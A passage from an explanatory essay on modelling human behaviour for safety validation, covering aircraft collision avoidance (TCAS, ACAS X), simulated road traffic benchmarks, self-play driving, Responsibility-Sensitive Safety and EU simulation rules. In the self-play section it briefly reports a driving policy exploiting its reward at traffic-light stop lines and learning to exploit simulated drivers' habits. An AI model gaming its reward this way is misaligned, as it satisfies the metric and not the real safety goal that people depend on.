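On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. The second crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS had chosen manoeuvres that would be safe if both crews followed them. When the first crew descended instead, the advice to the second crew became dangerous. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting this and instructing the second crew to climb. The logic at the time did not allow that reversal, and engineers later changed it to handle this situation.

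The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, also clarified the rules for pilots after the accident. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would put the aircraft in greater danger. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to separate it from others. These rules made pilots more likely to behave as assumed, and TCAS also depended less on that behaviour because of its new logic.

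### Making pilots easier to predict

Two aircraft at the same altitude have a problem like the one with the two identical levers, which Other-Play could not tell apart. The aircraft are safe if one climbs and the other descends, but there may be nothing to indicate which should do which. TCAS and ACAS X use the unique address of each aircraft's transponder to distinguish them. The aircraft with the lower address chooses first, then sends "Do Not Climb" or "Do Not Descend" to the other, which must choose a compatible advisory.

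The standards for these systems include the decision logic, written as pseudocode for TCAS and as computer code for ACAS X, so manufacturers do not design their own. The two systems use the same messages, which lets a new ACAS X unit coordinate with an old TCAS unit.

Messages help only when both aircraft are equipped, and they do not guarantee that pilots will comply. In EUROCONTROL's data, both aircraft received an advisory in only 172 of 1,084 encounters. Training removes some of the remaining uncertainty by teaching pilots one response to each advisory. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs and concludes that its training programme was effective.

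Encounters are also short. Collision avoidance systems are mostly active in the last minute before a possible collision, so small errors in the pilot model have little time to build up. By the bound given earlier, an error of 0.01 per step can change the return over 20 steps by at most 1.9 out of 20, a much smaller share than over 100 steps. The bound is still too loose to certify a very small risk.

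Pilots also have few chances to adapt to how the system behaves, since the European data contain about one first advisory per 7,000 flight hours. Their responses still depend somewhat on the alerting policy, because pilots who receive too many unnecessary alerts may stop trusting them. A system that looks safer in simulation because it alerts more often could therefore reduce compliance and lose part of that gain. The penalties for alerts discourage frequent alerting, but the designer has to estimate how much distrust each unnecessary alert causes.

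Some researchers have tried to assume less about the intruder. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting the intruder's manoeuvres, and instead treat the encounter as a game. Any such proof must still assume some limits on the intruder's behaviour, because no advisory could protect an aircraft from an intruder that can outmanoeuvre it and is trying to hit it. Formal safety rules for driverless cars likewise assume limits on what other drivers will do.

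### Drones and helicopters

ACAS X has separate versions for large drones (ACAS Xu), small drones (ACAS sXu), and helicopters and electric air taxis (ACAS Xr). The standards organisation RTCA published the standard for Xu in December 2020. The FAA signed the related order for manufacturers in February 2026 (FAA, 2026). RTCA's *SC-147, Traffic Alert & Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* lists the work on sXu as complete and on Xr as in progress. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, opened a draft of the Xr standard for comment in March 2026.

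Many drones cannot climb or descend as fast as an airliner, so their systems also advise turns, which are harder to coordinate. Opposite vertical manoeuvres always separate two aircraft, but the right combination of turns depends on the geometry. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn left or both turn right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best coordination message is less clear. ACAS Xu chooses the message using a second table, also calculated by dynamic programming.

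Gliders and ultralights may have no transponder, in which case they cannot exchange messages. A drone has to detect them by radar or camera and predict what their pilots will do. If the drone carries out its own advisories automatically, the designer does not need to model its pilot's response, but the other aircraft's pilot is no easier to predict.

Existing collision avoidance systems are poorly suited to helicopters. Rorie (2023) notes that TCAS II has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft, which matter much more for a helicopter than for an aeroplane, and that ACAS Xu is designed for a fixed-wing aircraft flown by a remote pilot. NASA completed flight tests of ACAS Xr with two crewed helicopters in October 2023. It has also studied how helicopter pilots respond when the system flies the manoeuvre for them.

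The need became more urgent in January 2025, when an American Eagle regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. TCAS worked as intended, but it does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes an MIT simulation of the accident's geometry in which only Xr consistently avoided the collision. This is encouraging, but one encounter cannot show how often Xr would help or how helicopter crews would respond to it. By mid-April 2026, the US House of Representatives had passed the *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026*, which includes a section on collision avoidance systems for rotorcraft and would require the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could give advisories at lower altitudes.

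New types of aircraft, such as air taxis, may have too few flight records to fit an encounter model, so engineers have to rely on expert judgement about where the aircraft will fly and how they will behave. Engineers can revise the models once the aircraft are in service, but the first approvals have to come before then.

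## Simulated road traffic: from recordings to agents that react

Simulated intruder aircraft can sometimes fly a fixed path without much loss of realism. Drivers watch each other constantly, so fixed paths are much less realistic in simulated road traffic.

Suppose a driverless car is about to join a main road from a slip road. In the recording, the human driver in its place waited for a passing car and joined behind it. The driverless car instead pulls out 16 metres in front of that car, travelling at 12 metres per second while the car behind travels at 15 (54 km/h). Whether the merge is safe depends on how the driver behind reacts, which the recording cannot show.

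### Log replay

In log replay, the car behind continues at its recorded 15 metres per second, so the two cars collide after 5.3 seconds if the tested car stays at 12. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed drivers seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never leave their planned route.

Replay can also make the tested car seem safer than it is. If the recorded driver slowed down for an unrelated reason, the replayed car slows down too, so a reckless merge in front of it looks safe.

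### Rule-based drivers

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000, makes simulated cars react to the vehicle ahead. It sets a car's acceleration to

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

The terms are:

- v is the car's speed, and v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road.
- a is the driver's maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking.
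- s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants.
- s₀ is the gap the driver leaves in stationary traffic, and T is the time gap the driver keeps when moving.
- Δv is how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead.
- δ controls how early the driver eases off when approaching v₀, and is usually 4.

On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. In the merging scene, let v₀ = 15, a = 1, b = 2.25, s₀ = 2 and T = 1, all in metres and seconds. The desired gap is 2 + 15 + 15 × 3/(2 × 1.5) = 32 metres, twice the actual gap. The acceleration of the car behind is therefore 1 − 1 − 2² = −4 metres per second squared, so it brakes at nearly twice its comfortable rate and the merge succeeds.

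A real driver might also brake, but might instead speed up to close the gap or take a second to notice the tested car. The IDM driver brakes every time. Montali and colleagues call such drivers overly accommodating. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) warns that a system trained among them can learn to exploit their habits instead of learning to deal with other drivers.

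Researchers can compare the two kinds of traffic in nuPlan, a benchmark from the driverless-car company Motional. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe its 1,282 hours of driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They tested several planners, the software that chooses a driverless car's path and speed, and scored each from 0 to 1. A planner that used IDM scored 0.73 among replayed cars and 0.76 among IDM cars. UrbanDriver, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, scored 0.68 and 0.67.

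Karnchanachari and colleagues caution that IDM traffic may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage, because both rest on similar assumptions about driving. But a planner that only drove straight ahead at a constant speed gained even more, with its score rising from 0.32 to 0.37. Some of the IDM planner's gain may therefore come from traffic that makes room for any car.

In nuPlan, only vehicles can react. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths because, as Karnchanachari and colleagues write, their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". As a result, some of the least predictable road users don't respond to the car being tested. If the car edges towards a crossing, a replayed pedestrian won't stop or hurry in response.

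### Drivers learned from recordings

A neural network can learn from recordings how drivers usually move. One such model, SMART, chooses each car's next half-second of movement from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses the next word from its vocabulary. SMART won the 2024 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a competition that the driverless-car company Waymo set up to compare such models.

Under the 2023 rules, each entrant received about one second of a recorded scene and simulated the next eight seconds 32 times, with up to 128 road users per scene. The organisers compared the simulations with the recording on nine measurements. Four describe motion: speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration. Three describe interaction: distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision. The last two are distance to the road edge and whether a road user leaves the road.

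For each measurement, the organisers sort the simulated values into a histogram and look up the probability of the recorded value. If the car behind slowed to 13 metres per second at some point in the recording, and a quarter of its simulated speeds fall in the bin that contains 13, the likelihood at that point is 0.25. A simulator that almost never produced such a speed would score close to 0. The organisers average these likelihoods over time, then combine the nine measurements, giving double weight to the ones for collisions and for leaving the road.

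This method handles uncertainty well. If a driver might either brake or carry on, a simulator scores best by producing both outcomes in realistic proportions. Montali and colleagues found that one model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 varied futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times.

| Simulated traffic | Score in the 2023 challenge |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.155 |
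| Constant speed and direction | 0.287 |
| Best entry | 0.645 |
| Exact copy of the recording | 0.722 |

The exact copy scores less than 1 because the organisers do not require a driver to brake at exactly the recorded moment, so each histogram mixes values from different times. Entrants could not submit this copy because they did not have the rest of the recording. But the exact copy is log replay, so traffic that cannot react gets the highest score in the table. The challenge measures how closely simulated drivers match what people did that day, given how the car among them drove.

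The challenge also let entrants control the driverless car in their own simulations, as long as they used a separate policy for it, so their simulated traffic was never tested with someone else's driving system. Montali and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing entries with driving policies that entrants do not control. They also note that no new road users could appear partway through a scene, although a real car has to watch for people stepping out from behind parked vehicles.

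Some entrants also discarded simulated futures that contained a crash, which could remove crashes that the driverless car had caused and make it look safer than it was. Even so, learned traffic crashes too often. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report that the best collision rate among the top 2024 models was about 4% and the best rate of leaving the road was 1% to 2%, while drivers in the recordings rarely or never do either.

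### Testing reactions separately

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests learned traffic models with a car they do not control. It takes scenes from nuPlan and gives this car a path that differs from the recording. The traffic model controls all the other road users. As the scene unfolds, it receives the car's past positions but not its future ones.

To find suitable paths, they ran an existing planner 16 times in each scene. They used rules to remove paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, broke physical limits or didn't affect anyone else. People checked the rest by hand and kept only those where other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision. This produced 2,636 scenes. The tested car changes its speed or timing in 937 of them, shifts sideways or changes lanes in 900, and goes in a different direction in 799.

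These paths do require a reaction. When Zhang and colleagues combined them with log replay, the tested car was involved in a collision in 83% of scenes. They then tested six learned models and also measured how realistic each was when it controlled every car, including the tested one:

| Traffic model | Average distance from recording (metres) | Likelihood of recorded motion | Collisions per scene with the tested car | Near-collisions per scene |
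|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | – | – | 0.983 | 1.538 |
| MTR | 2.550 | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.582 |
| CTG | 1.941 | 0.272 | 0.620 | 0.948 |
| VBD | 1.158 | 0.298 | 0.228 | 0.471 |
| SMART | 0.802 | 0.351 | 0.142 | 0.398 |
| CATK | 0.799 | 0.365 | 0.143 | 0.403 |
| TrajTok | 0.827 | 0.365 | 0.141 | 0.417 |

The two middle columns measure realism, and the last two measure reactions to the deviating car. The collision column counts only cars at fault, so it excludes cases in which the tested car rear-ended another car. A near-collision means a car came within half a second of hitting the tested car at their current speeds.

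Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic traffic models do not necessarily produce better reactions. CTG is more realistic than MTR on both measures, but its cars hit the tested car about four times as often as MTR's do. CATK, a version of SMART with further training, is more realistic than SMART but has slightly more collisions and near-collisions.

The first comparison is much stronger than the second. CATK and SMART differ by only about two collisions over all 2,636 scenes, so the extra realism seems to have made no difference. The three most realistic models also have the fewest collisions, which suggests that realism helps somewhat. But MTR, the least realistic model, has nearly as few. Some of its success may come from impossible driving, because its cars turned more sharply than the test's physical limit in 14% of time steps, compared with 5% for SMART.

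One of the scenes is almost the same as the merging example. The tested car joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the recording. With CTG, the car behind stays close to its recorded path and hits the tested car. With CATK, the car behind slows down, but not enough to avoid a collision. With TrajTok, it brakes in time.

Models also generally reacted better when they recalculated their plans more than once a second, because they responded to more recent information about the tested car. In earlier research on the Waymo challenge, however, realism scores were better when models recalculated less often than once every two seconds. When one model controls every car, no car can depart from the model's plans, and frequent recalculation mainly accumulates small errors. A developer who tunes a simulator for the realism score may therefore make its drivers slower to react.

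ReactSim-Bench checks whether simulated drivers avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey physical limits, but not whether people would respond in the same way. A simulated driver that always braked hard for anyone could therefore score well. The tested car also follows a fixed path, so it never brakes or swerves in response to the simulated drivers. Neither benchmark shows what the real driver behind the tested car would have done if the car had pulled out early. Finding that out would require recordings of people reacting to the tested system, and their reactions might change with the system's next version.

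### Self-play on the road

Simulated drivers can also learn by self-play, without copying anyone. Each car earns a reward for reaching its destination and loses points for crashing or leaving the road. A driver reacts to a car merging ahead because it has learned that collisions lower its reward.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained such drivers on scenes from Waymo's recordings, using the recorded vehicles' starting positions and destinations but not their driving. Training took a day on a single graphics processor. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8% of the drivers reached their destinations, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. They are far more reliable than the leading imitation models, but they still crash about once every 10 kilometres.

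Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), is much larger. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. It used no recordings of human driving. *SHRED* (2026) explains that a single policy controlled the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and that variety came mainly from the policy's input settings, including how much weight each agent gave to different rewards.

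Cornelisse and colleagues report that Gigaflow crashed once every 100,000 to one million kilometres in self-play. They compare this with one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. The rates are similar, but Gigaflow drove among copies of itself that all had the same habits, while human drivers share the road with people who may be drunk or looking at a phone.

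Outside benchmarks are a better test because the policy faces traffic it did not train with. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a system built on Gigaflow's ideas and intended for use in Tartu, Estonia. That system did worse than Gigaflow on two such benchmarks, CARLA and Waymax. But both are simulators too. CARLA's standard traffic follows hand-written rules, and Waymax builds its scenes from recordings of people who were not reacting to Gigaflow. Gigaflow's results therefore show that it can handle some unfamiliar simulated traffic, but not how people would react to it, how often it would crash among them, or whether regulators could use such results to approve a car.

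The Tartu system almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions, but it had problems that matter more on a real road than among copies of itself. It relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs, and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines. A driver who expects others to give way may do fine when they share that expectation, but a merging car has no guarantee that a human driver behind it will brake.

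### Doing well against copies

Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether self-play drivers can cope with other kinds of traffic. They chose 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and difficult turns. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane. The table gives average scores out of 100:

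| Planner | Among replayed cars | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | Among self-play cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 12.1 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 20.5 |
| PDM, a stronger rule-based planner | 20.6 | 24.0 | 30.4 | 29.1 |
| SMART | 37.7 | 27.7 | 36.2 | 33.3 |
| Self-play | 38.8 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 59.5 |

The self-play planner scored higher than the others in every kind of traffic, and its own best score came among copies of itself. The IDM planner also scored best among self-play cars, so the self-play planner's result alone does not prove that it had adapted too closely to its copies. SMART's best score came among replayed cars, perhaps because it imitates recorded drivers and so is likely to drive roughly like the driver those cars were originally reacting to.

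The collision rates are clearer evidence. The self-play planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself at any stage of training. It caused about ten times as many among IDM cars, and that rate did not steadily improve even after 100 billion steps of training. It caused the most among replayed cars. The planner had learned to react to the behaviour it met in self-play, as the agents in Overcooked and Hanabi had, and much longer training did not teach it to handle other drivers.

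The benefit of self-play may also depend on the alternative it is compared with. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a planner trained as the only learning car in mixed traffic with versions in which up to ten other cars used the same policy. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, even though they trained for twice as many updates.

Varying the rewards is one way to produce more kinds of driver. Distelzweig and colleagues followed Gigaflow in training a single network with many combinations of rewards, then picked settings that made it drive aggressively, normally or cautiously. Their method resembles the populations of partners in Overcooked, and it produced distinct driving styles. The cautious drivers collided slightly more often than the normal ones, probably because hesitating in dense traffic can cause accidents.

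But the extra variety did not make these drivers much more like people. On the Waymo challenge's 2024 realism score, the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers scored 0.67, 0.68 and 0.65 in the busy scenes. IDM scored 0.67, SMART 0.74 and the original recording 0.80. The self-play driver with a simple reward scored 0.64. The score has the limits described earlier, but these results suggest that self-play drivers can avoid collisions without driving as people do.

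### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Some driving conventions can't be inferred from a map or a reward. Karnchanachari and colleagues mention that Pittsburgh has its own customs about who goes first in left turns. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving system to a new city by self-play on that city's map, which shows where the lanes go but not who usually gives way. Copies of the system trained together could settle on a different custom from the city's drivers, without the training exposing the mismatch.

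Human-regularised self-play addresses this by combining the driving reward with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, much as piKL does in Diplomacy. In the merging scene, a driver trained this way still has a reason to avoid a collision, but the penalty discourages reactions that people rarely show, such as stopping dead to let someone in. Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced a version for driving in 2024. *SPACeR* (2025) says their method needs only a small amount of human driving data. SPACeR instead uses a large model trained on recordings to reward human-like movement, and claims results competitive with the best imitation models.

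*TerraZero* (2026) argues that the penalty ties behaviour to the recorded data and stops self-play from exploring freely beyond them. This is a reasonable complaint for a planner that only has to drive well, but when simulated traffic is meant to represent people, keeping it close to human behaviour is the purpose of the penalty. The harder problem, as in Diplomacy, is that the human model is least reliable when the tested car does something rare.

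*SHRED*, by contrast, uses no human driving data. It trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, giving each type its own rewards, goals and way of moving. Its pedestrians, unlike nuPlan's, can react to a car that edges towards the crossing. But they are trained to maximise a reward that the developers chose, whereas a real pedestrian may be distracted, in a hurry or unwilling to wait.

### Language models for rare events

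Ordinary traffic data contains few examples of people running across a road to catch a bus. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) creates such scenes by giving language models written instructions. For each simulated person, the model receives a role, an intention, and a description and picture of the surroundings. It selects a direction, speed and action, such as picking something up or getting into a car, and separate software turns these choices into smooth movement. Language models can also drive vehicles by selecting manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, which the simulator carries out.

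The researchers wrote more than 50 types of scene and placed them at various locations in nuPlan, making over 230 scenes. In one, bicycles scattered across the pavement force pedestrians towards the traffic. In others, the car must follow a traffic officer's instructions or decide whether to sound its horn.

In the scenes designed to test for collisions, however, the simulated people do not react to the planner under test. Gu and colleagues generated three versions of each scene in advance, then replayed the same movements for every planner. The movements may be new and unusual, but they have the same limitation as log replay. Replaying them saved a lot of computing. Testing one simple planner took 1.5 hours, whereas a separate set of scenes with live agents took 15.1 hours. The best planner in the collision tests scored 0.65 out of 1.

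Agents in the live scenes can react, for example to the horn, but each makes a new decision only every two seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time, so a simulated pedestrian could start to cross and not reconsider until the car had passed.

Gu and colleagues checked ten types of scene and found that the agents carried out the intended behaviour 89% of the time. The models therefore usually follow their instructions, but this is little evidence of whether people in the same situation would behave that way, or of how often the situation arises. The simulated pedestrians also moved at an average of 2.04 metres per second, about twice the 0.97 in nuPlan's recordings, although scenes of people running for a bus would raise the average. The simulated scenes are useful for finding situations that a planner cannot handle, but a planner's failure rate in them is not an estimate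 of its failure rate on the road.

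## Approving driverless cars on simulated evidence

Before a driverless car is on the road in large numbers, the authority approving it has to judge how often it will crash, using road tests, simulated tests or both. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that neither kind of test can show that a car is safe enough, and proposed driving rules backed by a mathematical proof. All three worked for Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology and develops self-driving systems, so they had a commercial interest in which standard regulators adopted.

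### The mileage problem

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at one in a million per hour, or one accident per 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. They think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, an estimate they base on airbags and aviation. That would mean one fatal accident in a billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

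Even these distances are too short to settle the question. Suppose a car has a fatal accident with probability p in any hour, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. The chance that they see no fatal accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). The paper proves that this is at least e⁻², or 13.5%, whenever p is below 0.1. For very small p it is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. A car that averages one fatal accident per million hours therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing a million-hour test with the same clean record as a car that never crashes.

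To cut that chance to 5%, the testers need about three times as many hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would cover three million hours in about four months, but three billion would take more than 340 years.

These figures depend on the paper's assumptions. The US government estimated about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or one per 83 million miles, so matching human drivers may take more evidence than the paper suggests. But an authority could accept less than a thousandfold improvement, and would then need far fewer than 30 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a test can measure them sooner.

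Changes to the software are the harder problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that testing must start again after a change to even one line of the planning code, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. A developer who updates the software every few weeks would never finish testing.

Testers can also count events that are more common than accidents, such as *disengagements*, in which a safety driver takes over because the car has made an unsafe decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car tested on empty roads will have few disengagements, and that near-accidents may not predict the rare, difficult accidents that matter most.

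A European Commission working paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, tested two such warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead identifies the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and the time to collision about 83%. These measures could help an authority monitor a fleet, but they do not show that a driverless car with half as many near-crashes would have half as many fatal accidents.

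### A simulator checked with the old policy

Simulated miles are cheap, so a developer could drive 30 billion of them after every update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a short proof that this may not work:

1. A driving policy π has accident probability p on the road and p̂ in the simulator.
2. The developer has somehow established that p and p̂ differ by less than one in a billion.
3. The developer replaces π with a new policy, π′. With a probability of one in 100 million, π′ makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident.
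4. The old policy never made this manoeuvre, so the validation did not test how the simulated drivers respond to it. They may simply drive on as normal.
5. The simulator then misses an accident probability of one in 100 million, at least ten times the error that the developer had established for π.

The simulator is still as accurate as before for π. The pricing simulator failed in the same way.

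Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy. The changed-policy proof doesn't establish this on its own, but step 2 lends it some support. To know p to within one in a billion, the developer would have to drive π for billions of hours, and would then no longer need a simulator to find out how safe π is. The simulator would be useful only for π′, where the guarantee no longer holds. In a footnote, they also claim, without proof, that validating a simulator of human driving, including reckless driving, is even harder than creating a safe autonomous driver.

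### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every new policy, but a weaker guarantee is available if the new policy rarely acts differently from the old one. If each hour is treated as a separate drive, and π′ departs from π in at most a fraction d of hours both on the road and in the simulator, then switching policies can change the accident probability by at most d in each setting. So if the simulator's error for π was at most ε, its error for π′ is at most ε + 2d.

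With the paper's numbers, taken as rates per hour, ε is one in a billion and d is ten in a billion, so the error is at most 21 in a billion. That is far too large for a developer who has to show a rate of one in a billion. But a developer who only had to show a tenfold improvement on the human rate, from 1,000 in a billion to 100 in a billion, could tolerate it. The odd manoeuvre in the proof is a serious problem mainly because the safety target is so strict.

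But d is often large. An update that makes the car brake a tenth of a second earlier changes something in almost every hour, which makes the bound useless. The developer then has to assume that people respond similarly to similar actions. This is plausible for slightly earlier braking in light traffic, but less so when a driver at a junction is deciding whether to pull out, because a small change in the car's speed could change the decision. The bound also assumes that people react only to what the car does in front of them. If pedestrians learn that the new version always stops, they may step out more often even when it drives exactly like the old one.

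A developer can also restrict what the new policy may do. For example, the software could block any manoeuvre if there are no records of how people react to it. The coverage constant of Dann and colleagues, described earlier, would then be finite. If the new policy entered each kind of situation at most three times as often as the old one, the simulator's average error would be at most three times as large as under the old policy. The error has no such limit for the odd manoeuvre, because the old policy never made it. However, under this restriction the car can't use a better manoeuvre until someone has tried it among real drivers.

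### Assuming limits on other drivers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) to avoid predicting other drivers. RSS assumes limits on what others will do and requires the car to stay safe as long as they keep within those limits. It is a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

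RSS formalises five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any accident it can without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. They cannot prevent every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

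The first rule leads to a formula for the minimum safe distance behind another car:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0. The terms are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
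- B is the most the front car is assumed to brake.

The formula covers the worst case within these limits, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rules allow. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, all in metres and seconds, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

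The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction. The rear car can hit the front car only after the distance between them falls below the safe minimum. At that moment, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and brake. It must keep braking until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it must not set off while the distance is unsafe. Either way the cars have not collided, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. With several cars nearby, the car works out a limit on its acceleration for each of them and obeys the strictest.

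The rules also apply to the merging car from the previous section, which pulls out at 12 metres per second, 16 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15. With the same limits, the safe distance is 43.1 metres, so the merge would create a dangerous situation. A simulator has to predict whether the driver behind will brake, but under RSS the merge is unacceptable even if that driver usually does.

However, RSS can't require that the car never affect anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that would allow a lane change only if every other driver could continue undisturbed, because a car that followed it would block traffic. They expect other drivers to make some reasonable adjustments.

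The paper deals with sensors separately. Developers can largely test them on recordings, because what a camera sees depends only slightly on what the car plans to do next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target, provided the car has independent sensing systems that can compensate for each other's errors. They say planning can't be validated this way, because other drivers respond to what the car does.

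### Where the limits come from

The guarantee fails if someone exceeds the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the rear car has no way of knowing exactly how hard the car in front can brake. The choice of B makes a large difference to the distance in the example:

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (m/s²) | Safe distance (metres) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 48.2 |
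| 8 | 56.5 |
| 10 | 61.5 |
| No limit | 81.5 |

A driverless car needs an assumed limit on how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. Without one, it must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable values, which could differ for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. If the car assumes a limit of 8 m/s² and the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 metres too short in the worst case.

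Regulators would need data to justify those values. Tyre grip limits how hard an ordinary car can brake on a dry road, which helps set the value for braking, but nothing similar gives a useful limit on when a pedestrian will step off the kerb. A regulator would have to choose a value that people very rarely exceed, and measuring such rare events brings back part of the mileage problem.

This is still easier than validating a full simulator of human driving. Any recording of a car braking hard is relevant to B, whatever was driving behind it, and a software update does not make the recording useless. But the limits may depend on the policy too. A driverless car that leaves a 56.5-metre gap on a busy motorway gives other drivers room to move into it. Drivers who know that the car will always give way may cut in more closely than they would in front of a person. Records of traffic without driverless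 cars would not show this.

The guarantee is also about blame, but an authority cares about harm as well. A car could follow every rule and still often be hit from behind, perhaps because it brakes where people don't expect it to. RSS is a good way to rule out certain mistakes, but an authority would still need evidence of the overall accident rate.

### The EU's credibility assessment

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs *type approval*, an authority's confirmation that a type of vehicle meets the rules, before it can sell that type. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It lets manufacturers use simulated tests as evidence if they can show that the simulation is credible.

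The credibility assessment covers five areas: how the manufacturer manages its simulation tools, how experienced its teams are, what the simulation is for and what its limits are, where its data come from, and how well the manufacturer has checked the simulation. As part of that checking, the manufacturer must show that the code works as intended, identify the inputs that affect the results most, compare simulated results with real ones, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. If the results are uncertain, it must add safety margins.

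The manufacturer puts all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews the handbook and may run physical tests of its own. The outcome sets the conditions under which the simulation may count as evidence.

The regulation contains very little about the behaviour of other road users. Validation may cover separate parts of the simulation, and the regulation lists examples of each. The sensor examples are radar, lidar and cameras, and the vehicle examples are steering, braking and powertrain. "Road user interaction" appears once, in brackets, next to the road network and the weather as part of the environment. The regulation includes no separate test of whether simulated people respond realistically.

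The regulation does not set numerical standards for sensors or vehicles either, and leaves the manufacturer to define the thresholds. But a manufacturer can check a braking model by braking a real car on a track and comparing the stopping distances, whereas it can't check a driver model by repeating the same driver's first encounter with a car. Aviation authorities had a standard pilot model, and EUROCONTROL was able to find its shortcomings by comparing it with radar data. The credibility assessment has no standard driver model to test in this way.

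The regulation distinguishes *closed-loop* testing, in which simulated objects respond to the tested system, from *open-loop* testing, in which they don't, as in log replay, but it does not specify when a manufacturer must use one or the other. A manufacturer could therefore submit a merging test in which the car behind follows a recording, and the assessor would have to notice that this car cannot react to the merge.

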